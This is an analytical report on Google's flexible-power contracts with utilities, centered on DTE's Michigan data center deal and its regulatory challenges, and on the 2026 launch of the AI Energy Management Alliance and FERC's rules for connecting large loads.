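The later supply may well burn gas. DTE announced in August 2026 that it would seek approval for two gas plants, of 1.4 GW and 700 MW. *How data centers factor into DTE's 20-year power plan* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that the utility's long-term plan includes both. The smaller plant has the same capacity as the generation DTE still needed to identify, but it may not be meant for Google, because DTE also has to replace its coal plant at Monroe. Harris had told investors in October 2025 that each additional 1 GW data center after Saline could require a new gas plant.

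If Google's 350 MW were as dependable as a power plant and lasted for the whole contract, it could replace half of the smaller gas plant. DTE could also be using it as a stopgap until that plant opens. The two uses would lead Michigan to build very different amounts of gas generation, and it is unclear from the public figures which one DTE intends.

Fisk also objected that the contract lets DTE build "up to" 1,600 MW of renewables and 480 MW of storage, and wanted the commission to require the full amount. Ryan Lowry, a DTE spokesperson, answered that the utility was committed to what it had filed, but DTE could build much less and still comply with that filing.

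DTE has a financial reason to build, because utilities normally earn a return on their investments and Google has agreed to pay for these. The greater danger is that DTE builds late, not that it fails to build. Hundreds of wind, solar and battery projects in Michigan are waiting to connect to the grid. By 2025, developers across the US had withdrawn 75% of the connection requests they made between 2000 and 2020, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research cited by Planet Detroit. If DTE's solar farms and batteries open late, it may have to ask Google to cut its electricity use more often, or run its existing coal and gas plants harder.

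Katie Duckworth, a lawyer at the Environmental Law & Policy Center, wanted the commission to encourage large customers like Google to pay for rooftop solar panels and batteries in people's homes as another source of capacity. Google is already funding virtual power plants in PJM and California, so it could do something similar in Michigan. Its Michigan announcement included a $10 million fund for local energy programs such as insulating homes, but that is separate from the 2.7 GW.

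### Minimum bills and exit fees

The arguments about capacity are relevant to how much demand response DTE will need from Google. Nessel's main objections concerned cost recovery and would apply equally to a data center that could not cut its power use.

A utility that builds for a 1 GW customer must pay for the equipment even if the customer uses less power than planned. Minimum billing protects the utility by charging the customer for at least a set share of the power it contracted for. DTE's contract sets that share at 80%. Nessel asked for at least 90% in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (2026). If Google used only 600 MW, it would pay for 800 MW with an 80% minimum and 900 MW with a 90% minimum. The cost of the remaining 200 MW or 100 MW could fall on DTE or its other customers.

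Demand response should have little effect on the minimum bill. Utilities usually charge large customers based on their highest demand in the month, and cutting power use for a few hours at other times does not change that peak.

Nessel also wanted Google to pay more if it left early. The payment would equal the full monthly charge for all the power Google had contracted for, multiplied by the number of months left. If Google left after 12 years, it would owe eight years of full charges. That would protect other customers almost completely, but it could leave them better off than if Google had stayed, because DTE might find another buyer for the power. A fairer rule might subtract whatever DTE earned from that buyer.

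DTE replied that the commission could approve or reject the contracts but had no authority to change their terms. It also pointed to the Saline contracts as a precedent. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025), those contracts last 19 years, also set minimum billing at 80%, and require at least ten years of minimum charges if the customer leaves. Nessel answered that the commission should ignore the precedent because nobody had been able to contest those terms.

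Even if DTE is right about the law, the commission can put a good deal of pressure on a utility by attaching conditions to its approval. It did so in the Saline case, as the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) describes. One condition required DTE to cut power to the data center before other customers in an emergency. Such a cut is a last resort to prevent a wider blackout, whereas demand response is meant to keep the grid from reaching that point.

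DTE also promised not to try to collect its losses from other customers if Google went bankrupt or DTE could not recover its costs for some other reason. Nessel doubted that this would protect them. A large loss could damage DTE's credit rating, which would raise the interest it pays to borrow for everything it builds. Customers could then pay that extra interest through their bills. The risk of bankruptcy is small with a customer as rich as Google, and Alphabet's support reduces it further. Google is more likely to need less power at this site than it expects today, and the minimum bill matters most in that case.

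Google and DTE said that Google would pay the full cost of serving the data center. Google had made a similar promise earlier in March, when it and other technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to supply the power their data centers need and pay for any grid upgrades. Duckworth was concerned that nobody yet knows the full cost. The data center could raise wholesale power prices or require new transmission lines, and the commission will have to decide in later rate cases how much of those costs to assign to Google.

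### The $1.7 billion benefit

DTE claims the contracts will save its existing customers nearly $1.7 billion over 20 years, an average of $85 million a year. DTE Energy (2026) explains that a large new customer shares the fixed costs of the grid. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and a peak of 10 GW needs to collect $100 a year for each kilowatt of peak demand. If it adds 1 GW of demand with no new fixed costs, it needs only about $91.

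The benefit shrinks if serving the new customer adds costs that the customer does not fully cover. DTE's estimate therefore depends on how well it has predicted the cost of plants and lines it has not yet built. The utility said it would present its cost-benefit analysis in future rate cases, so the commission had to approve the contracts before it could compare the forecast with results.

Nessel asked the commission to make DTE track both costs and benefits. Otherwise, Nessel argued, DTE could keep the savings as profit instead of lowering household bills. Of the cost-recovery proposals, this one is the most relevant to demand response. If DTE pays Google to cut its power use, other customers need to know whether the payments exceed the savings, as customers in Indiana do.

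At the latest PJM auction price, avoiding the need for 350 MW of capacity would save about $42 million a year, half of the average annual benefit that DTE claims. Michigan's price may be quite different because DTE belongs to MISO, not PJM, and DTE has not said how much of the $1.7 billion, if any, comes from demand response. But if its estimate assumes that Google will cut 350 MW at every peak, Google's failure to do so could eliminate much of the benefit.

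### Approval and the petition for rehearing

DTE had asked for a decision by September 10. To save time, the commission agreed to review the evidence itself without a judge's proposed decision, according to MarketBeat. The ruling still came about three weeks after DTE's target date. Allnutt (2026), in *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*, reported on October 1 that the commission had approved the contracts unanimously.

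The approved terms include minimum billing at 80%, the level DTE wanted, and a 15-year payment guarantee. The guarantee is better protection than the ten years of minimum charges in the Saline contracts, but it is five years shorter than the Google contract. Assuming it covers the first 15 years of service, Google would owe three more years of payments if it left after 12, rather than the eight Nessel had proposed.

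Two weeks later, the township's planning commission approved the site plan, the last major permit the project needed before construction, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026).

Nessel petitioned the state commission for a rehearing on October 30, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026). She asked the commission to add stronger protections or reject the deal, Law360's *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval* reports.

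Much of the petition concerns how the commission compared costs with benefits. The commission accepted DTE's proposal to add them up over the whole 20 years. In a statement published by The Alpena News as *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE's Google data center contracts* (2026), Nessel's office says the commission conceded that other customers would subsidize the data center from 2035 to 2038.

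Suppose other customers gain $120 million a year for 16 years of the contract and lose $55 million a year for the other four. Their net gain is $1.7 billion, so the deal passes DTE's test. But if the losses fall in 2035 through 2038, a household that lives in DTE's territory only during those years would still lose money.

Looking at the whole period is reasonable because a new power plant often costs customers more in its early years than later. But the test is a much weaker way to hold DTE to its forecast. If the benefits fall short in 2036, DTE can argue that they will arrive by 2047, and the contract will be over before anyone can prove otherwise. Yearly tracking, with a limit on how far customers can fall behind, would address this without requiring a gain every year.

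The petition was still pending in mid-November. The commission had denied similar requests in the Saline case in March (Michigan Public Service Commission, *MPSC goes big on batteries*, 2026), and Nessel then challenged the Saline approval in court.

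## September 2026: the AI Energy Management Alliance is launched

On September 16, 2026, about two weeks before Michigan's regulators approved the DTE contracts, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA). The alliance wants data centers across the United States to get faster and larger grid connections if they agree to draw less power when supply is tight. It has to persuade regulators, utilities and grid operators to make this change, because it cannot connect data centers or rewrite utilities' rules itself.

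The alliance grew out of the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, a group founded in 2014 that lobbied for demand-response companies. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told reporters before the launch that the older group had become largely inactive. *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that the new version focuses on AI data centers and on getting regulators and utilities to reward them for flexibility.

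Frank Lacey, an energy industry executive, is the alliance's executive director, but its founders have made most of the public statements. Sivaram spoke for Emerald AI, and Josh Parker, the head of sustainability at Nvidia, spoke for that company. Google's spokesman was Tyler Norris, its head of advanced energy market innovation, who led the Duke study before joining the company.

Sources differ on the number of members. Sivaram wrote of 18 member companies, and Harder counted 20 companies and organizations. Stan (2026), in *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres*, names 18 launch partners besides the three founders, for a total of 21. The partners include the AI company Anthropic, the chipmaker Analog Devices and five power companies: AES, Constellation, National Grid, NRG and RWE. The other 11 are Calibrant Energy, Camus, ClearPath, Encoord, Fluence, Generate Capital,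 GridUnity, PassKey, Splight, Verrus and Voltus.

Several of these partners already do business with Google. Fluence supplied the battery at Google's Belgian campus, Voltus runs the virtual power plant that Google is funding in PJM, and AES owns one of the Indiana utilities that want to supply Google's data centers. But the partners do not include any of the five utilities that signed Google's demand-response contracts, or any of the US regional grid operators whose rules the alliance wants to change. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which also build very large data centers, are not partners either.

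### What the alliance asks for

*Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) sets out four principles. The alliance wants utilities and developers to agree on a data center's duties before it connects to the grid. These duties include curtailment, responding to emergencies such as the loss of a power plant, and ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief grid disturbance.

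Ride-through can conflict with how data centers protect themselves. When lightning hits a power line, the voltage may dip for a fraction of a second, and a data center's equipment may switch to backup power. If many sites do this together, as they did in Northern Virginia in July 2026, the grid suddenly has too much power. A flexible data center may have to keep drawing power through a fault, then cut its use a minute later when the grid operator asks. Choosing equipment for both tasks before construction is easier than replacing equipment afterward.

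The alliance also wants common technical requirements and performance measures, and more sharing of operating data. In June, experts interviewed for *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) said that data centers and utilities were still looking for shared operating guidelines. EPRI's five classes of flexible customer are a start, but even the size of a cut in demand depends on how the utility measures it.

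For example, a data center with a 500 MW connection might be drawing 440 MW on a hot afternoon and drop to 400 MW when the utility calls. That is 100 MW below the size of its connection, but only 40 MW below what it was using. A utility that pays for reductions should care about the 40 MW, while one deciding whether its lines can support the site should care more about the 400 MW, because that is the most the site will draw when the grid is short. A useful standard would have to report both the reduction from actual use and the maximum draw during a shortage.

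The alliance wants faster routes to connection in return for "credible and verifiable" commitments. Parker calls these routes "risk-adjusted" without defining the term, but a utility could apply it by giving more credit to cuts it can enforce. If two data centers each promise to shed 100 MW, but the utility can switch off that load itself at only one, it might count 100 MW there and 60 MW at the other until that operator has a good record. Sivaram told Harder that only "verifiable and enforceable" cuts should earn a faster or larger connection, a test that a contract with a target but no penalty would fail.

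The alliance's last principle is that connection charges should reflect a data center's actual costs and benefits to the grid, including the upgrades it makes unnecessary. If a 500 MW site would need a $60 million substation but a site limited to 350 MW at peak times would not, the flexible site shouldn't have to pay for the substation.

That is reasonable if the utility never builds the substation. But other customers' demand may grow, and the utility may need it five years later anyway. At a 7% interest rate, postponing a $60 million project for five years is worth about $17 million, so a discount of the full $60 million would leave other customers paying the difference. Parker mentions both avoiding and deferring upgrades, and a fair charge would depend on which one happens.

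The alliance describes itself as technology-neutral. It wants utilities to judge a data center by how quickly, how predictably and for how long it can reduce its grid use, whatever equipment or software it uses. This suits utilities, which need the reduction in demand, and the alliance's members, who sell many of the competing technologies. It could be worse for people living near the data centers, because Parker's four principles set no limit on emissions. A data center that ran diesel generators, as Amazon's did in Indiana in January 2026, could in principle get the same faster connection as one that slowed its chips.

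### Is there room for 100 GW?

The alliance's best-known figure is 100 GW, the amount of new demand that the existing US grid could take on if data centers were flexible. *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass* (Blum, 2026) reported it in March as a long-term goal of "up to" 100 GW, enough for about 75 million homes. In August, Emerald AI put it at more than 100 GW, according to *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (The Next Web, 2026). The figure is close to the Duke study's 98 GW, which assumes that new loads cut their annual energy use by 0.5%.

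*Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) sets the condition that data centers be "just moderately flexible" during the grid's worst hours. "Moderately" is accurate for a cut of 0.5% in a year's energy, but not for the hour of peak demand, when the new load in the Duke calculation has to stop drawing power entirely.

If 100 GW of data centers could cut only 25%, like the Phoenix cluster, they would add 75 GW at that hour. Batteries could supply the 75 GW, but doing so for four hours would take 300 gigawatt-hours of storage, and some shortages last much longer. Without that storage or equivalent on-site generation, the utilities would need new power plants. The cut would still save them 25 GW of capacity, which is a large benefit but a quarter of what the slogan suggests.

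This is why Johnson and colleagues think the practical limit is about half the alliance's figure. The alliance could answer that it expects many data centers to have their own batteries and generators, but then much of the spare grid capacity would come from new equipment that someone has to buy.

### Would electricity rates fall?

Sivaram also cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that each 10% increase in grid use lowers electricity rates by about 3.4%. As in DTE's $1.7 billion estimate, the savings come from spreading fixed costs over more sales.

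If a utility sells 10% more electricity without adding fixed costs, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls by 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%. For the whole rate to fall by the estimated 3.4%, fixed costs must make up about 37% of it, which is plausible. Sivaram doesn't say whether the 10% means a tenth more than today or ten percentage points more, for example a rise from 53% to 63%. In that example, sales would rise by 19%, and fixed costs would need to be only about 21% of the rate.

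On the first reading, a household paying $150 a month would save about $5. The Duke figures imply an average US demand of roughly 400 GW, so that saving would require about 40 GW of constant new load nationwide. If Johnson and colleagues are right that about 50 GW is practical, rates could fall by around 4%.

Those savings depend on data centers paying at least their share of the fixed costs, which large discounts would prevent, and on the new demand not raising the cost of generating electricity. The new demand may well raise that cost, because utilities would have to run their more expensive plants for more hours. The estimate is therefore better evidence that flexible data centers could lower rates than that they will. It does support the alliance's claim that a flexible data center is likely to be cheaper for other customers than an inflexible one of the same size.

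### The rules regulators were already writing

The alliance launched while regulators were deciding how to treat flexible customers. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, issued orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* lists the six as PJM, MISO, the Southwest Power Pool, and the operators for California, New England and New York. FERC preliminarily found that the operators' rules might be unjust and unreasonable because they dealt poorly with data centers and other large loads.

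In its "show cause" orders, FERC told each operator to justify its rules or reform them. Sivaram described the orders more narrowly, writing that FERC had directed the operators "to make room" for customers who limit their draw in return for faster connections. The operators had 60 days to respond, according to the reliability specialist Sam Coffey, and 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that FERC chose separate orders over a single national rule because the regions have different markets and had made different amounts of progress.

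Flexible data centers were nevertheless a central subject of the orders. Grid operators mostly sell firm transmission service, which entitles customers to power at all times except in emergencies, so they must build enough lines to meet demand at every hour. With non-firm service, operators can cut customers off when transmission capacity or power supplies run short. The law firm Van Ness Feldman reports that FERC told operators to consider services for customers that can reduce their power use, and temporary or non-firm service for customers waiting for grid upgrades. According to the law firm Day Pitney, FERC commissioner David Rosner argued that flexible customers connect faster and lower costs for others because they need fewer upgrades and less generation.

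A data center on temporary non-firm service might run almost normally for three years while the utility builds a new line, and then move to firm service. Under a permanent arrangement, the utility might never build the line. The alliance's principles cover both, but only the permanent arrangement saves the full cost of the upgrade.

Another commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," he said (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

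The Southwest Power Pool was already ahead of the others. Earlier in June, three months before the alliance launched, FERC approved the pool's non-firm service for large loads, which helps data centers start quickly but lets the operator cut their service when the grid is strained. *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (Howland, 2026) describes essentially the same bargain as the alliance's.

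Texas has its own grid, and its operator, ERCOT, was not among the six grid operators that received orders. Sivaram wrote in September that ERCOT was finalizing rules to let controllable data centers connect sooner. A controllable load can raise or lower its power use on the operator's instructions, much as a power plant adjusts its output. This gives the operator more certainty than an agreement that lets the data center decide how to respond to each request.

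Sivaram's third example is Silicon Valley Power, the municipal utility of Santa Clara, California, which has launched what Sivaram calls the nation's first flexible-load interconnection program. The program offers data centers more grid access in exchange for verified flexibility that the utility can call on, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI軟體新創Emerald AI獲1.5億美元融資 估值破10億美元* (2026). Emerald AI works with the utility on the program, so the company's business would also benefit if the program succeeds.

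### What Nvidia and Emerald AI brought

When the alliance launched, Google already had demand-response contracts, and its partners had products and trials. Emerald AI sells Conductor, the kind of control software that its team tested in Phoenix. Conductor manages computing jobs and can also use a site's batteries and generators.

Nvidia offers DSX Flex, a tool for data centers that use its Rubin chips. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium* (2026), it manages a site's grid use, generators and batteries, partly in response to signals from utilities.

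Sivaram describes six demonstrations around the world as proof that the approach works. 商傳媒 reports that Emerald AI has validated its software at multi-megawatt scale in facilities in Arizona, Illinois, Virginia, Oregon and London. But the Phoenix and London trials were far smaller, and those are the ones for which the company published detailed results.

Blum reports that Emerald AI aims to speed up connections while maintaining "the five nines", or 99.999% reliability. That allows about five minutes of interruption a year, but a data center might have to reduce its power for 40 hours. Both can be true only if the reliability figure applies to the protected jobs. This fits with Sivaram's statement that customers' critical tasks ran at full performance throughout the trials, but the other jobs slowed down or stopped.

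The most important test will be in Manassas, Virginia, where Digital Realty, a data center developer, is building a site designed around Nvidia's and Emerald AI's technology. S&P Global (2025) calls it the Aurora facility, the name of the DCFlex demonstration that EPRI planned for late 2026. Blum puts its size at 96 MW. The site had not opened when the alliance launched. Sivaram wrote that the partners would turn it on "later this year", as they had also said in March.

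A 25% cut at Manassas would free 24 MW, enough for a utility to notice on its own meters. The test would also include the cooling and other equipment that the Phoenix measurements left out. The results will apply less to ordinary commercial data centers if most of the jobs are Nvidia's own research, because Nvidia can decide for itself how much delay to accept.

Nvidia and Emerald AI had been recruiting energy companies for months. In March, Nvidia (2026) announced that the two were working with AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra on flexible data centers. AES, Constellation and National Grid later joined the alliance. National Grid had worked with Emerald AI on the London trial and had agreed to help it develop technical standards for flexible data centers in the UK.

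### What the founders stand to gain

Emerald AI has the most direct interest in the alliance's success. If regulators offer faster connections only to data centers with verified cuts, developers will need software to make the cuts and records to prove them. Investors are already betting on that demand. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $250 million in February, and in August Emerald AI raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion.

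Nvidia is both a founder of the alliance and an investor in Emerald AI. It took part in the startup's $24.5 million seed round, which Axios' *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power* (2025) reported in July 2025, and in both of its 2026 rounds. The value of the stake is probably a minor consideration, because Nvidia's main business is selling chips, and customers have little reason to buy them for a data center without electricity. Nvidia's head of global energy, Marc Spieler, told Blum that flexible developers might get almost immediate grid connections, and that Nvidia wanted as many data centers as possible on the grid instead of running on separate power supplies.

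Axios also lists Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, among the individual backers in the seed round, so the investment was his own and not Google's. Dean could profit if Google's lobbying helps the startup, but that is a weak explanation for Google's decision to join the alliance. Google builds data centers on such a scale that years of delay would cost far more than any gain on a startup's shares, and it already has its own software for reducing their power use.

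Other members have interests too. RWE, which generates electricity, invested in Emerald AI in August. Companies that own existing power plants could sell more electricity if data centers used more of it when demand on the grid is low. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told Blum, "We don't have a supply problem; we have a peak problem." These companies would also face less competition if flexibility made some new plants unnecessary.

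Voltus would benefit if a data center could meet its obligations by buying demand reductions elsewhere. Dina (2026) reports in *'Electricity is now the constraint'* that Voltus sells capacity to the grid and to large users such as Google.

It is important that someone outside the alliance checks the cuts in power use, because nearly every member gains when a regulator accepts a promise of flexibility, and other customers bear much of the cost if the promise fails. The alliance's argument can still be right despite its members' interests, since a utility can save money by connecting a flexible data center even if Nvidia sells more chips as a result.

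### Criticism of the plan

Greenbaum (2026), in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance*, suggests that developers may stick to standard designs if flexibility saves less money than Sivaram expects, especially if those designs let them open sooner. The alliance responds that flexibility should itself be the quickest way to open. This is convincing where a grid operator offers flexible projects a faster route. Elsewhere, developers would be paying for batteries or accepting idle chips in the hope that the rules will change.

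Greenbaum's other objection is that success could make matters worse. If flexible data centers are easier and cheaper to connect, companies may build so many that total demand still strains the grid. For instance, if each site cuts its demand by 30% at the peak, it adds 70% as much to peak demand as an inflexible site. Building 43% more sites would cancel the benefit.

The founders don't deny that they want more data centers. Parker presents the alliance as a way to accelerate AI infrastructure, and Sivaram argues that data centers connected to the grid bring in revenue that helps pay for the grid. Sivaram also warns that developers who can't get a connection will build their own power plants, competing with utilities for scarce turbines and transformers. So it's fair to compare grid-connected data centers with off-grid ones, as well as with having none. But that argument is about electricity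 costs, and many local objections are about other things.

Flexibility would do little to address neighbors' concerns about noise, land or water. Greenbaum suggests that using less power could also save cooling water, but a data center that cuts its demand for a few dozen hours a year uses almost as much electricity, and probably almost as much water, as one that never does.

The alliance has its best chance of winning people over on electricity prices. Harder cites a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, published on the day of the launch, in which 84% of Americans said they were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. In the same poll, 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans wanted developers to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need.

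The alliance can say that flexible data centers need fewer upgrades, but it may have more trouble explaining why some of them should also pay lower connection charges. Sivaram conceded to Harder that power-flexible data centers are "a wonky topic".

### After the launch

SiliconANGLE reports that the alliance's first priority was to develop best practices for flexible data centers, including how to respond to power outages. The alliance also planned to work with utilities on connections and to lobby state and federal officials. Since then, the most important developments for its plans have come from regulators.

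In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision did not rule out the alliance's approach, in which a data center volunteers for curtailment in return for a better connection. But it showed that federal regulators can't settle everything, so the alliance will also have to make its case state by state.

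By mid-November, five regional grid operators had sent FERC proposals to change their rules (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Others focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

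PJM's one-year review could help any data center, flexible or not, and a developer who can connect that quickly has less reason to offer to curtail power use. The alliance's bargain is therefore most valuable where the ordinary queue stays long. The filings are also weak evidence of the alliance's influence, because FERC had ordered the operators to justify or change their rules three months before the alliance launched.

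## How far the earlier contracts explain Google's role in the alliance

Google has said little about why it helped found the AI Energy Management Alliance. Harder reported that Tyler Norris, Google's spokesman at the launch, told reporters the company had committed 1 GW of demand it could reduce through agreements with utilities nationwide. That commitment is Google's contribution to the alliance and does not explain what the company hopes to gain from it. Michael Terrell, who announced the contracts, and Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, have both explained why the company wants flexible data centers, but neither appears to have explained publicly why it joined the alliance.

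The other two founders give the contracts very different weight. Sivaram cites them, along with Emerald AI's own trials, as a strong track record, and writes that Google "runs" a nationwide portfolio of roughly a gigawatt. Norris's word, "committed", is more accurate, because most of that gigawatt was probably not yet available when the alliance launched. "Nationwide" also overstates the reach of contracts with five utilities in the South and Midwest.

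Parker, writing for Nvidia, does not mention Google's contracts and presents the alliance as a way to broaden the work that Nvidia and Emerald AI were already doing with energy companies. Nvidia had announced that work in March, four days after Google announced its gigawatt of demand response, and Google was not involved in Nvidia's project. Two of the energy companies in the project later joined the alliance, but none of the utilities with Google contracts did. Parker had an obvious reason to promote Nvidia's project, and the utilities may have stayed out because they did not want to join a campaign led by their own customers. Even so, nothing in the membership suggests that the alliance grew out of Google's contracts.

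### The contracts and the alliance's principles

If the contracts had served as a model for the alliance, they should resemble its four principles. They do so only in part:

| Principle | Where the contracts match it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Duties settled before connection | Google and DTE signed the Michigan contracts before construction | Fort Wayne was already connected; the method in Minnesota is still open; no public terms on ride-through |
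| Standard metrics and shared data | One Indiana program follows PJM's rules; the Minnesota target uses MISO's units | Google negotiated each contract separately; most figures are confidential |
| Faster connection for credible commitments | Google presents the three newer contracts as a way to connect sooner | No utility has said how much time the cuts saved; the public Minnesota terms include no penalty |
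| Charges that reflect costs and benefits | Google pays for new supply in Michigan and transmission upgrades in Arkansas | No public estimate of the upgrades that the cuts avoided |

The closest link between the earlier contracts and the alliance is the argument for faster connection. When Google announced its first two contracts in August 2025, it argued that demand response lets large loads connect more quickly and reduces the need for new power plants and transmission lines. The alliance made the same case 13 months later. But the alliance could have found the idea elsewhere, since the Energy Department had recommended faster studies for customers that agree to curtailment, and the Southwest Power Pool was already designing such a service.

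The widest gap is over data. Wittenberg reports that Google won't disclose the exact terms of its agreements, although it has published posts and videos about occasions when it helped a grid. A company that chooses which events to publicize will naturally choose the successful ones, but planners also need to know about late responses and cuts in power use that fell short.

Parker's principle calls for standard ways of sharing operating data, partly so that grid operators have the information they need. Google could satisfy it by reporting to each utility in confidence, without publishing anything. Each utility would then have only a small private record and could not compare its results with the others'. Google could publish the size, length and result of each cut, and the notice given, while still keeping its prices secret. But in Indiana, a Google executive supported keeping the contract's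 terms confidential.

The Indiana contract penalizes Google if it fails to cut its power use, while the public version of the Minnesota contract only sets a target. If the alliance persuades regulators to require enforceable commitments, Google may have to accept firmer terms than it negotiated in Minnesota. It would be hard to explain the push for enforceable commitments as an attempt to spread Google's existing contracts.

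### Experience and credibility

Google's experience is valuable to an alliance that has to persuade cautious utilities. Emerald AI's trials showed that software can reduce a cluster's power use for a few hours. Google's contracts show that a utility will include a data center's promise to reduce power use in a long-term supply agreement, and that a state regulator will approve it.

Sivaram also knew about Google's work well before the contracts. Recalling the Energy Department's 2024 advisory report, he told Wittenberg that "Google did this but no one else talked about it." This supports the idea that Google's experience helped inspire Emerald AI, and so indirectly the alliance. But the first contracts to cut machine-learning power came a year after that report, so they can't have been the inspiration.

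The contracts are much weaker evidence of reliability. Google reported reducing machine-learning power in all three of its Omaha events, but a system that failed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. If each event is an independent test, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 63%. The limit would fall to about 14% after 20 straight successes and about 3% after 100.

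The daily cuts in Europe and Taiwan add little to that record because Google scheduled them in advance. The calculation also shows why Google itself would benefit from shared data. Five utilities with 20 successful events each could together provide much stronger evidence than any one of them, if they measured the cuts the same way.

The earlier contracts explain why Emerald AI and Nvidia would want Google as a partner better than they explain why Google would want to join them. Google could have kept signing contracts and left the lobbying to companies that sell flexibility software. The founders have not said publicly when they began planning the alliance or who proposed it. The contracts would look more important if Emerald AI and Nvidia said they had approached Google because of them, and less important if the three companies had agreed to form the alliance before Google had much of a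 track record.

### A common set of rules

Google was asking regulators for new connection rules well before September 2026. In the fall of 2025, FERC opened a case at the Energy Department's request and invited comments on how to connect very large customers to the interstate transmission system. Google urged it to approve faster connections, according to Latitude Media. Astrid Atkinson, chief executive of the grid software company Camus, said that comments from Google, National Grid, Constellation and others fitted well with approaches that reward customers for being flexible or bringing their own capacity. Camus, Google, National Grid and Constellation were all later members of the alliance.

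Emerald AI sought rules similar to those Google wanted. Sivaram wrote to FERC in November 2025 that software could act as a "virtual transmission line" by moving computing from a strained grid to one with surplus wind power. At that time, about ten months before the two companies launched the alliance, Google had announced demand response with only two utilities. A shared position in a federal case could have brought the founders together without the other three contracts.

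In comments to the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission grid, Google asked for transmission products that reward large customers for flexible demand. It cited the Southwest Power Pool's conditional service for large loads as a precedent. Google also commented in a Pennsylvania case on statewide connection rules and tariffs for large customers, describing itself as a large developer across the PJM region. Because Google operates under so many sets of rules, it has good reason to want them to be more alike.

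Google's choice of Norris as spokesman also fits this explanation. He works on modernizing power markets to cope with demand from AI, according to DISTRIBUTECH's conference profile *Tyler Norris*, and does not run Google's data centers. Terrell had written in March that Google was working with states, regulators and utilities to modernize planning, and that EPRI's DCFlex program was developing ways to count demand response as capacity. The alliance extends that work into lobbying.

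Separate contracts also take time to approve. Indiana's regulator took nine months to approve the Fort Wayne contract, and Michigan's took more than six months to approve DTE's. If a utility offered flexible service under a standard tariff, Google could sign up without a new contract review each time. The alliance's principles don't guarantee this, but common requirements would be a step toward it.

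Google also seems to have been content to proceed one utility at a time. Bisnow reported in August 2025 that the company expected to reach similar agreements with utilities across its expanding data center portfolio. Terrell later told Wittenberg that each arrangement was unique because it depended on the data center, the utility and the utility's mix of power plants. Common rules could standardize how utilities measure a cut in demand, but some data centers would still be more flexible than others, and a solar-heavy grid would still have different peak hours from one with plenty of gas.

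Custom contracts also benefit Google by letting it negotiate bill credits, keep its prices secret from competitors and, in Minnesota, provide capacity from another source instead of cutting its own computing. Wittenberg says Google uses its software "to jump to the front of the grid connection queue." If every flexible data center gets a faster connection, Google loses some of that lead.

Google might accept this loss because mandatory cuts could be worse. Regulators were going to write rules for data centers with or without the alliance, and PJM had already proposed mandatory curtailment. By helping to found the alliance, Google could argue for voluntary cuts in return for a faster connection before more regulators chose mandatory ones. Google has not given this reason, but it would be consistent with the company's filings and its advice to MISO to use flexibility sparingly.

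Google's next deals could help test how far a wish for common rules explains its role in the alliance. That wish will look more important if Google starts using standard services, such as the Southwest Power Pool's, instead of new custom contracts. If Google keeps negotiating special terms even where a good standard service exists, the convenience of common rules was probably not the main attraction.

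### Slow connections

Faster access to power is the best-documented reason for Google's interest in demand response. Tom Wilson, a technical executive at EPRI, told Wittenberg that large technology companies were interested in flexibility because "it can get them connected months to years faster." Stan reports that the alliance, in its launch announcement, named power rather than capital or chips as the main limit on building US data centers. On Alphabet's investor call about its energy strategy, Corio said electricity needs had become "front and center" for Google's data centers and had led the company to an "energy first" approach.

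By a rough calculation, a data center that agrees to cut its power at times in exchange for an earlier connection can gain far more computing time than it loses. A 500 MW data center that cuts its power by 150 MW for 40 hours a year might lose about 40% of its computing during those hours, if idle chips still draw a quarter of their full power. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 16 hours a year, or 320 hours over a 20-year contract. Connecting the whole site one year earlier would gain 8,760 hours, about 27 times as much.

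The gain is smaller if the utility could have supplied most of the site anyway. If 400 MW were available from the start, getting the last 100 MW a year early would add computing equal to 1,752 hours of the whole site running at full power, still more than five times the computing lost over the contract. Some jobs cannot wait, and a missed deadline may do more harm than a count of lost hours reflects, but the contract could cause an operator considerable inconvenience and still be worthwhile.

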